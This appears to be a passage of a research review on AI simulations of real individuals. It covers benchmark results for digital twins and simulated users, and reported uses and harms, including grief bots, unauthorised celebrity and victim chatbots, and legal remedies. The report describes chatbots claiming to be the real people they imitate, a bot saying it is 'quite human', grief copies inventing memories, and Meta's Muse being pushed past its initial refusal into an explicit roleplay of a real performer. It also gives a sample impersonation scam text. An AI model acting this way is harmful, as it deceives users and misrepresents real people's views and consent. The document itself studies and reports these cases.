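These results do not rule out using twins to try out a questionnaire or to choose which version of an experiment to run. For these uses, Peng and colleagues offer a more favourable comparison. On a new question, the twins needed no real answers to match the correlation with people's answers that an XGBoost model reached after training on about 180.

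### Newer models, fine-tuning and replies from defenders

In *Database Report*, the journal version of their paper, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) suggest treating the first results as a lower bound, since researchers are still looking for the best way to build twins. This is reasonable, but the improvements so far are small. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with its output randomness set to the minimum did best overall, raising the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments, did worse as a basis for twins, perhaps because it builds on an older Llama model.

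Newer models have improved more at reproducing average results than at telling people apart. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 classic effects in Zhang and Ma's test, while the other five models reproduced 5 to 7. In the test on political hostility, GPT-5.4's average error was about half that of GPT-4.1 mini (23.3 points compared with 44.8), but the correlation within groups rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. The newer Qwen model had a slightly smaller average error than the older one, but also a slightly lower correlation. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those studied, but the results so far don't suggest that a stronger model will automatically be better at telling people apart.

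Some defenders set a lower standard. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts that every twin loses information about its person, and requires only that it behave as a similar person might and that twins match people on aggregate measures. That standard may be enough for market research, but not for a twin that answers on someone's behalf, because the twins of two similar people could be swapped and still meet it.

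Simile, a company founded by researchers behind Smallville, is training models on interviews, observations and randomised trials. ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale* (2026) reports the company's claim that its system is 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers and far more accurate than general models. Better training data could well help, especially in reducing the twins' excessive rationality. But Twin-2K-500's twins scored 88% on a similar measure, and their answers to new questions correlated with people's at only about 0.20.

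## Predicting what a person will do next

The Columbia studies tested whether the twins matched people's answers, but people do not always act on their answers, as Bridget's payments into office collections show. Next-action prediction tests a simulacrum against a record of what the person did. A program shows the model the record up to some moment, then checks the model's guess against what the person did next.

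### The task

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, write the task as a function:

aₜ = F(a₁ … aₜ₋₁, r₁ … rₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ, P)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, o is what the person saw at each step, r is any reason the person gave for an action, and P is a profile of the person. The language model serves as F. The next action may be a click or a search in a shopping log, and in a chat it is the next message.

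A program can score predicted clicks by exact match. Predicted free text almost never matches exactly, so researchers either ask the model to pick the real option from several or have another model rate how similar the prediction is to what happened.

### Real shopping sessions

For the *OPeRA* dataset, 51 Amazon customers shopped as usual for four weeks with a browser extension that recorded their clicks, searches and the pages they visited. The extension occasionally prompted them to explain an action they had just taken. They also completed a questionnaire about their background, personality and shopping habits, and could choose to give a short interview. The main test covers 902 actions by 15 of these people.

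In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned a small model on the same dataset. The table shows how often each model predicted exactly the right action.

| Model | With the person's profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 8.3% |
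| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | – | 32.0% |
| The same, with written reasons for each action | – | 35.1% |

The profile didn't help the models predict the exact action. GPT-4.1 got 194 actions right with it and 199 without it. But the profile did help all four prompted models slightly in predicting the kind of click, such as opening a review or choosing a size.

The hardest actions to predict were searching and leaving. GPT-4.1 did not reproduce the wording of any of the 76 searches in the test. It predicted 5 of the 40 times that shoppers gave up and left, while Claude and Llama never predicted that anyone would leave. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

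Lu and colleagues also used a much larger set of 31,865 Amazon sessions. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.9% of actions, and the fine-tuned Qwen model predicted 17.3%. The prompted models bought too often and rarely changed a search, while real shoppers searched 2.8 times per session on average. When one shopper typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned model predicted this correction, but Claude predicted a click on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that models buy too much because developers optimise them to complete tasks.

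Fine-tuning probably produced these gains mainly by teaching the model how shoppers in general behave, rather than how a particular shopper does, because the model's input contained the current session but no profile of the shopper.

The scores for predicting whether a session ends in a purchase should also be compared with a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.0% and the fine-tuned model 33.9% on F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. About 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same share, a program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24%, higher than DeepSeek-R1.

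The exact-match scores can't be compared with people's own retest consistency, because nobody can go through the same shopping session twice as if for the first time. Lu and colleagues point out that some clicks are half random and that the same person might not repeat a typo. Even a perfect copy of the person would therefore score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

### Two minutes ahead on a phone

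*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) predicts what people will do on their phones. A vision model turned screenshots from 20 people, collected over four weeks in 2021, into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The paper's system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next 8, which cover about two minutes. It writes down what the person seems to be doing, uses this text to search its notes on their earlier behaviour, then revises its reasoning and makes a prediction.

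The researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. Gemini 3 Flash rated each prediction from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched what the person did. A score of 0.5 means roughly the right actions with some details wrong. LongNAP averaged 0.38. Gemini averaged 0.27 when prompted with examples from the person's past, and the small model scored 0.21 with ordinary fine-tuning.

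The same judge supplied the reward during training, so LongNAP may have learned to make predictions that the judge scores highly but that are no more accurate. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions themselves. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons and the best version of Gemini won 59%, which supports the ranking.

Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5. The figure rose to 26% for the tenth of cases where the model was most confident, as measured by how closely its repeated predictions agreed. An assistant that acted only on these confident predictions would still be wrong about three times in four.

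Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores from 0.30 to 0.46. The two people LongNAP predicted best were also by far the easiest for Gemini to predict from only their last 16 actions. They probably repeated the same few actions, which a model can predict without other information about the person.

Training on the particular person seems to have helped. A shared LongNAP model, trained on ten people and tested on five others, averaged 0.26, while those five people's own models averaged 0.38. The test items were not identical, since Gemini's scores for the same five people also changed between the two tests, though by much less. A stricter check would be to run one person's model on another person's phone log.

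### How errors add up

In the shopping tests, the model receives the person's real history before every prediction, even if its previous prediction was wrong. A digital twin acting alone gets no such correction, so if a copy of Bridget wrongly accepts the invitation for Friday, it may go on to book a taxi and tell her sister that somebody else will have to go to the hospital.

Suppose a copy chooses correctly 80% of the time until its first mistake and 50% afterward. Its chance of being right at step t is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹.

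| Step | Right, with the real history | Right, with its own history | No mistake so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 69% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 62% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 54% | 11% |

Even without snowballing, the copy would get through ten steps without a mistake only 11% of the time. Snowballing also lowers its accuracy at each later step.

*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a benchmark called BehaviorChain, which contains 15,846 behaviours of 1,001 people and characters, in chains of 10 to 20. At each step the model reads a profile, the story so far and the present situation, and must pick the real behaviour from four options. Llama 3.1 70B was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 56%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the real earlier behaviours with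 the model's own choices, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 42.0%.

A second measure, chain accuracy, gives more credit for consecutive correct choices. It adds up the length of the current correct run at each step, then divides the total by the score of a perfect chain. A chain of right, right, wrong, right scores 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4 out of a possible 10, or 0.4, although three of the four choices were correct. GPT-4o scored 0.16.

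BehaviorChain takes its behaviours from novels and biographies, so it is weaker evidence about private individuals than a real log. Models did better on older books, probably because more of that material was in their training data. Authors also select events that make sense in a story, and novels rarely record repetitive actions such as opening the same app many times a day.

### TwinVoice and the next message

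In TwinVoice, the model predicts a person's reply. Du and colleagues give it the person's earlier writing and a new post, message or scene. The model either picks the person's real reply from four options or writes the reply itself.

| Setting | Source | Wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Chinese microblog posts | Real replies by other users | 53.9% | 46.9% |
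| Interpersonal | Telegram messages in several languages | Written by GPT-5 | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Narrative | Eight novels | Written by language models | 90.2% | 89.4% |

Du and colleagues suggest that real interaction is harder to simulate than fiction, but who wrote the wrong options could also explain the difference in accuracy. In two of the settings, a person wrote only one of the four replies, so a model can look for that one. (The paper describes the wrong Telegram options as real messages in one passage, but as generated by GPT-5 in its account of how the dataset was built.) Accuracy is far lower in the social setting, where people wrote all four replies. That makes the social setting the best test of whether a model can tell one person from another.

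Writing a reply was harder than choosing one. GPT-5, which was also the judge, had the highest average score for similarity to the real reply, 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The benchmark scores opinions, memory, reasoning, wording, tone and sentence form separately. In the detailed results, models did best on wording and opinions and worst on tone and memory. The paper's abstract instead lists memory and sentence form as weak points. The author's copy in the Personal Imitation Game had similar faults.

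Three human annotators who did not know the writers also tried 50 of the social items. Their majority vote was right on 66% of them and GPT-5 was right on 60%, a difference of three items. This sample is too small to show that people are better at the task.

### Keeping to an assigned trait

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, tested whether a described trait affects what a model does. The benchmark, from October 2026, has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each model receives an invented profile with hundreds of details, including the trait, and then an everyday errand that doesn't mention it. A vegan persona, for example, has to choose a meal in four settings:

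- a questionnaire with plant-based and meat dishes
- a chat in which an assistant keeps suggesting animal products
- a restaurant website
- a desktop ordering app

For most tasks, a program checks the result, such as the contents of the order. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept fully to the assigned traits in 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 50.5%.

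Models that passed a scenario in one setting did not always pass it in the others. The researchers compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that exist in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of the scenarios in each setting but only 64.3% in all four, and the weakest model passed 37.9% in all four. Part of this inconsistency is chance, since 8% to 26% of the results changed, depending on the model and setting, when the researchers reran two of the models on the same tasks.

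In some failures, the model used the software correctly but made choices the person would be unlikely to make. When playing someone sceptical of social media, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 successfully set up a new device but filled it with photo-sharing and public feed apps. Models can also show skills the person would not have, as when one playing a primary-school pupil solved formal algebra.

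### Why keeping to a profile is not fidelity

The people in *AgentPersonaBench* are invented, so there is no record of their behavior to check a prediction against. If a profile says that someone is vegan, the right answer follows from that word, so the score measures how well a model acts on a description. A real vegan may do things the description wouldn't predict, such as buying a ham sandwich for a child or eating the cake at a funeral.

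Bridget's profile would include her disapproval of office collections. A benchmark built in this way would probably count it as a failure if a model had her pay £20 towards Tom's present, although that is what she does. A model that follows profiles more strictly could therefore imitate her less accurately.

The tasks also put the trait in the prompt and make the choice depend on it. With a real person, someone first has to infer the traits from a record, and many actions don't depend on any listed trait. Knowing that a shopper is conscientious, for example, isn't enough to predict which of forty kettles they will click on. This may be why the profiles in *OPeRA* were of so little use.

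Companies already use invented profiles to try out products. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such studies. In one, about 98% of simulated visitors reached the sign-up page of a professional network, but only about 1% said they would register. In their explanations, the visitors mentioned identity checks and the privacy of their documents. The paper presents such findings as hypotheses to test on people.

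Profiles change the results. In another of these studies, simulated clients judged two revisions of a contract letter. Acceptance was 17 points higher for the first revision than for the second when the clients had profiles, and 16 points lower when they did not, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Neither result shows which version real clients would prefer. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersonaEval* that simulated users of surveys, chatbots and websites behaved consistently with their profiles, but they leave comparison with real users to future work.

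### Simulated users are too easy to deal with

Developers also use simulated people to test other AI systems. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles flight bookings or shop orders for a customer played by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks.

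The simulated customers were too polite. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulated customers were also too clear, giving all their details at the start and showing much less uncertainty than people about what they wanted. They were too patient as well, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained or pushed back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

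The researchers combined six measures of likeness into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings that users give it afterwards. For each behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness would score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

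Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how closely it resembled real people. Specialised training didn't reliably help either. Four small models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The index compares whole groups, so even a perfect score would not mean that a simulator had matched any particular customer.

Real customers might differ from the simulators even more than the participants did. The participants were paid to request bookings they did not need, and someone about to miss a flight would probably be less patient.

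In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the shopping tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. The choice of simulator also affected the agent's apparent ability. The same agent completed 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

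The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with simulated customers. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The rise from 0% to 30.8% is partly an effect of selection, since an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the agent's average with simulated customers on all the shopping tasks was about 68%.

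The simulator was more accurate for some groups of people than for others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would miss the difference in how well the agent served the two groups.

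## Reported uses and harms

People already use copies of real individuals outside research, with and without those individuals' agreement. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and interviews with small groups of users. A well-documented case proves that a use or harm can happen and often shows how, but it can't show how common it is, because reporters pick striking cases and nobody counts the uneventful ones. Reporters also rarely compare a copy's answers with the person's own, so their stories are poor evidence of how closely the copy matches the person.

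### Stand-ins for executives and teachers

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, used Claude to build an agent that is meant to think and write like him. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it helped him draft texts, and he was so impressed that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now talk to the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before bringing something to him.

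These two uses carry different risks. Allaire can correct a draft before anyone else reads it, but he isn't there when an employee asks the agent for his opinion. If the agent criticizes an idea that Allaire would have liked, the employee may drop it, and Allaire may never hear of it.

Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, sends some of the people who want his advice to Lennybot, a chatbot that imitates him and has about 100 conversations a day. A reporter asked it about launching a peanut brittle company and said that her customers would be children. It replied, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, that her real customers were the parents. Many business advisers would give the same sensible advice, so the reply doesn't show that Lennybot reproduces Rachitsky's own views. Rachitsky is pleased with the bot, but he also advises Delphi, the company whose software he used to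 make it.

Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him instead. The school also runs an online course in which students practise pitching their start-ups to video avatars of professors. Close imitation matters less in this course, since a student can benefit from a hard question even if the real professor would never have asked it.

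### A mother's copy and a journalist's

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travels for work, built a copy of herself to advise her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the account she gave to *Business Insider*. She uploaded screenshots of her texts with her son, along with documents about her values and the family's rules. Her son asked the copy how to persuade her to let him spend time at a coffee shop in Chicago. Part of its answer was that his mother "very much values new experiences". Baldeo said her first reaction was that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning".

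In one anecdote, a teenager used a copy of his mother to predict which argument would work on her, a use she had not intended. A salesperson or a fraudster could use a copy of a customer in the same way, without pretending to be that customer. The anecdote is weak evidence that the copy predicted the mother well, because her son might have thought of the argument unaided.

In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a journalist gave a two-hour interview to the system that Park and colleagues had used with more than 1,000 people. A week later, the journalist and Park questioned the resulting agent.

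| Subject | The agent's answer | The journalist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A secret | Loves astronomy | True, but hardly revealing |
| Family dogs in childhood | Yes | True, though the interview mentioned only dogs the family has now |
| An embarrassing moment | Fell onto a table of snacks at a college party | Never happened |
| Belief in God | No specific religious upbringing, but a connection with something greater | Close to the journalist's own view |
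| Advice to a past self | "Embrace uncertainty a bit more" | Echoed the previous day's journal entry |

The agent didn't speak like the journalist, who came away feeling "hollow". That is unsurprising, since Park and colleagues built these agents to predict attitudes, not to imitate speech. Park explained that the system makes its best guess when it lacks the true information.

The advice about uncertainty impressed the journalist most, but it would suit almost anyone, especially someone who had just gone freelance. An agent built from another person's interview might have given advice that felt just as fitting.

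### How people build copies of the dead

Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, distinguish services by whether the person being simulated takes part before death. HereAfter and Re;memory help living people preserve their memories. Project December users upload material from someone who has already died. CBS News reports that start-ups now use emails, photos and voice recordings to simulate people who have died (*AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*).

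Many mourners use a general chatbot instead of a special service. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a copy of someone who had died for at least a month. Seventeen had used the general chatbot Doubao. Users chose what information to give the copy. One woman entered the history of her relationship with her boyfriend, and a man supplied his friend's habitual phrases. Another woman shared warm memories of her grandmother but left out anything the family would consider shameful.

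The users also corrected the copies. One told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another excused a copy's memory lapses because his uncle had been old and might well have forgotten things. A mourner's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of fidelity, since the dead person can't object and the mourner supplies the record, edits the result and explains away some of its errors.

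### Emotional fit and accuracy

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 bereaved people each talked with two chatbots based on someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. The researchers gave GPT-4 each participant's description of the person's character and way of communicating. An operator passed messages between the participant and the model, lightly editing some replies. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes.

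Most participants found the first-person copy more immediate. One said it gave her the closure she had needed. Another thanked it for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. But another participant preferred the third-person version because it felt less like impersonation, and several ignored the difference and addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa".

Manning and colleagues conclude that emotional fit mattered more than factual accuracy. But much of what felt right or wrong to participants was style, which a copy can also get wrong. One man's copy of his stepfather got the stepfather's background right but used a greeting he would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. Another participant's grandmother said "mija", a Spanish endearment, but the copy added other Spanish phrases that she would not have said. The model had no messages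 from her to imitate, so it probably imitated a generic Spanish-speaking grandmother.

A simulation can also match a person by accident. The researchers did not know that one participant's grandmother had talked at people rather than with them. Because of this habit, the participant found the third-person narrator more like her grandmother than the first-person copy was.

People who only imagine such a conversation seem to care more about accuracy. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports concerns that an inaccurate copy would distort the dead person's identity. One participant expected to find a copy "ridiculous" if it differed greatly from their memories. This is consistent with the experiment, where people who noticed a wrong phrase reacted in much the same way.

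### Invented memories and fear of dependence

One woman Li and Lan interviewed showed an old photograph to the copy of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the copy had made it up.

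A living person could confirm or deny a story told by their copy, but here the only other witness was dead. The story was also affectionate and plausible, so the woman had little reason to reject it. The interviews can't establish that she came to believe it, but they show how a copy can make a user doubt her own memory by filling gaps, as copies commonly do.

Users also changed the record in gentler ways. One said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side, because she did not want him to become like that. Another woman felt guilty for having thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. The copy seemed to forgive her, and she felt better, although she knew it wasn't real. The comfort is a real benefit, but the forgiveness came from the model, and no one can know whether her grandmother would have forgiven her.

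Participants in both studies worried about dependence, though those in the American study worried mostly about other people, such as a brother who was still trying to make sense of a death. These fears concern long-term use, but the American participants had used the system only once. Li and Lan interviewed longer-term users, most of whom reported relief, but they recruited online and required at least a month's use, which would have excluded anyone who found the first conversation upsetting and stopped. So neither study can show whether such copies help or harm mourners on average.

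### Copies without agreement

On 2 October 2024, Drew Crecente received an automatic alert that the name of his daughter, Jennifer Ann Crecente, had appeared online. An ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. A user of Character.AI, a site where people make and share chatbots, had created one with her name and yearbook photograph. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the profile presented her as a living expert on video games and journalism. The description did not match her interests and may have come from an AI-written biography that confused her with her uncle, who founded a video game news site.

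Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that the bot had taken part in at least 69 chats. The girl's father asked the company to remove it and received an automated reply. Her uncle complained publicly to his almost 31,000 followers, and an hour and a half later the company announced that it had taken the bot down. Her father said that other families might not have a relative with an audience. They might not have an alert set up either, so there are probably more such bots than are known.

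The bot seems to have contained nothing of Jennifer Ann beyond her name and face, and her father never talked to it. It still caused him great distress, and he told the newspaper that the inaccuracies were beside the point.

In March 2025, Megan Garcia found bots imitating her son, Sewell Setzer III, on the same site. She was already suing the company over his death by suicide at 14. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the bots used his name and picture, and his family's lawyers said that one offered calls in his voice. The company removed the bots. Earlier bots on the site had imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

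Chatbots on such platforms have also imitated living people. In 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of bots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. Over several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. People had interacted with that employee's bots more than 10 million times, a total that includes invented characters as well as celebrities.

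Meta said it had created the employee's bots for product testing and its rules allowed celebrity characters if they were labeled as parody. Some of the bots had no label, and the company deleted about a dozen shortly before the story appeared.

*'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reports a later case involving Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Vanniall, an adult performer, had heard from fans that they practised talking to her with chatbots, so she posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse at first refused to portray her as someone who never says no, and said that her professional work does not show what she would agree to in private. After more prompting, it produced an explicit role play in which the simulated Vanniall accepted every advance.

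Vanniall had recently had to threaten to call security on a fan who tried to pull her away at a convention. She tested whether Muse would discourage such behaviour and found that it encouraged it. Because this was one test by someone looking for a failure, it shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. It also does not show that practising with such a copy changes how fans behave. Simulated customers have the same fault, as they are far more agreeable than real ones. When the copy is of a named person, that agreeableness misrepresents what she would consent to.

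### Writers' names on other people's advice

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly introduced Expert Review, which offered AI-generated suggestions under the names of well-known writers and scholars, living and dead, such as Stephen King and Carl Sagan. The company had apparently not asked any of them for permission. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that Grammarly disabled the feature in March 2026, after experts complained that it misrepresented their voices. The journalist Julia Angwin sued the company the same day.

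One suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her as calling this a deception that could end a journalist's career. She also said the edits made sentences "worse, more complex", according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026).

According to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Grammarly described the advice as "inspired by" the experts' published work and stated in a disclaimer that the names did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. So the company didn't claim that Angwin had written the suggestions, but a reader who saw her name beside one could reasonably assume she would recommend something like it.

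The philosopher John Kaag, who criticised Grammarly's approach, had helped make a chatbot for the company Rebind. He recorded 30 hours of commentary and answers about Thoreau's *Walden*, and the chatbot inserts his actual words into its conversations with readers. This greatly reduces the risk of attributing to him an opinion he doesn't hold, though the chatbot can still choose the wrong passage. It can also only answer in his words when his recordings cover the question.

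### Documented fraud and warnings of it

Criminals imitated people's writing long before language models existed. Gupta and Ishihara recall the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which killers sent text messages in their victims' names to mislead investigators. The killers deliberately copied details of how the victims texted. Both cases had appeared in the forensic literature by 2008. Jamie Starbuck kept up a similar deception for almost three years by sending emails in his murdered wife's name.

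These killers had to study their victims' messages and write the imitations themselves. A language model could do that work for many targets at once, with little human effort. According to Gupta and Ishihara, a 2023 report by the European police agency Europol warned that models could be misused for fraud and phishing, and mentioned their ability to imitate the style of particular people. Gupta and Ishihara's paper gives the hypothetical example of a fraudulent message in the style of a manager or a relative.

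Imitating a face or voice requires different technology and different evidence from imitating someone's writing. *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (Talker News, July 2026) reports a doctor's complaint that an account took dozens of her videos, changed her accent with AI and used them to sell hair products. If her complaint is accurate, this is commercial deception with AI, but it doesn't show how well a model can write like her.

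The sources document people imitating private individuals' texts and the use of AI to alter a doctor's videos, but they describe AI imitation of a private person's writing for fraud only as a risk. Such fraud may well have happened, but someone who receives a convincing message can't easily find out whether a model wrote it, and police may have no reason to ask.

### Why a copy need not be accurate to deceive

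An imitation that fails stylometric tests may still deceive people. Most prompted models failed such tests almost every time when Gupta and Ishihara tested them, but a person who receives a text sees a name, perhaps a photograph or a familiar account, and a request that may fit what they already expect. They don't measure the text's LUAR distance from earlier ones.

A fraudster could impersonate someone by using one correct fact, without imitating their style. For example, a fraudster who obtained the messages between Bridget, the invented veterinary nurse, and her colleagues could text one of them from an unknown number: "Hi, it's Bridget, this is my new phone. Could you send me the £20 for Tom's present?" None of this is in Bridget's style, but the colleague is busy, knows about the collection, and may put the punctuation down to the new phone.

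An imitator has few chances to make a mistake in a single message. If each message has a 10% chance of giving the imitation away, independently of the others, a single message goes undetected 90% of the time, but a conversation of 20 messages goes undetected only about 12% of the time. A test based on long conversations will therefore underestimate the danger from short ones.

A fraudster can also succeed when most attempts fail. If 1,000 people each receive a false request from their manager and 980 recognise it, a researcher would call the imitation very poor, but the other 20 might still send money. An imitator with someone's entire message history could do much better. The best imitations in *IMPersona* passed as the real person in 44% of chats, even though the judges knew that AI was involved.

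### Misattributed views

When people trust the name on a poor imitation, they attribute views to someone who doesn't hold them. Examples are Angwin's supposed editing advice and the Taylor Swift bots' invitations to her home and tour bus. Readers can be misled about what the person is like even if they don't believe the person wrote the words.

The better a copy is, the harder its remaining errors are to spot. If an executive's agent answers 95 questions out of 100 as the executive would, employees can't tell which five answers are wrong, because all of them are in the same voice and draw on the same internal documents. Better imitation of style makes this worse unless the agent also becomes better at matching the executive's opinions. Errors can also be biased in one direction. The Columbia twins were less in favour of deportations than the people they copied, and stand-ins with the same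 bias would misreport their owners' politics.

A simulation can describe a person's opinions correctly and still attribute to them something they would not have said. For example, Bridget thinks office collections are a racket. If Tom asks a simulation of her whether she minded paying for his present, an accurate one might tell him that she did. Bridget herself would probably have told him she was glad to, and she has the right to decide which of her opinions Tom hears.

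Telling users that they are talking to an AI solves only part of this. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Loh that the Crecente bot was not quite impersonation, since it seemed clear that it was an AI model, but that it wasn't parody either. Some bots contradict their labels. In November 2026, a Character.AI bot playing Oscar Wilde answered that it was "quite human", as Phillips records in *The Ticker Tape*. Users who believe the label may still be misled about the person's views. An employee who knows that the "Jeremy Allaire skill" is software may leave the conversation convinced that they know what Allaire thinks.

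## Legal and technical protection against imitation

Laws against digital copies of people mostly protect the face and the recorded voice, and a copy that only writes uses neither. Suppose Bridget, the invented veterinary nurse, has a former boyfriend, Callum, who exports three years of their messages and builds a chatbot that texts as she does. He uses no photograph or recording. Bridget's options depend on which law she turns to and on what Callum does with the chatbot.

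### What each kind of law protects

| Feature | Right of publicity (US states) | Data protection (EU and UK) | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Usually, against commercial use | Yes | No |
| Face | Usually, against commercial use | Yes | Only a particular photograph, usually for the photographer |
| Voice | In many states, against commercial use | Yes | Only a particular recording |
| Private messages | No | Yes | Yes, for their writer, if original enough |
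| Writing style | Not by statute, though a famous style might count as part of an identity | Probably, when linked to the person | No |
| Opinions | No | Yes | Only their wording |

Fraud law has no column because it doesn't protect any of these features as such. It forbids deceiving people for gain, by whatever means.

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The United States has no federal version, and state protection varies, according to the online encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. Courts have sometimes read the right broadly. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White pursue a claim over an advertisement that didn't use her name or face but showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a letter board. A famous novelist could similarly argue that an unmistakable prose style identifies its author. Bridget would have a weaker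 case, because strangers wouldn't recognise her texting style and Callum isn't selling anything.

Data protection law is more promising. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. By the same reasoning, Bridget's messages are personal data, and the chatbot's statements probably are too if Callum presents them as hers, even when they are false. But the regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so Callum is probably exempt if only he talks to the chatbot, though a company that hosts it for him still has duties. If he opens it to the public, he loses the exemption, and Bridget can demand erasure and complain to a regulator.

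Bridget also owns the copyright in what she wrote to Callum, as long as it is original enough. "il do the spaniel if u do the parrot" may be too short, but a long message about her mother's illness would probably qualify. Copying her wording can infringe, and close paraphrase can also infringe, but copyright doesn't restrict writing new sentences in her manner. In 1987 J. D. Salinger stopped a biography that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. A chatbot that repeats whole sentences, as Gemini did with the Amazon reviewers, therefore carries more legal risk than one that only imitates her habit of dropping apostrophes.

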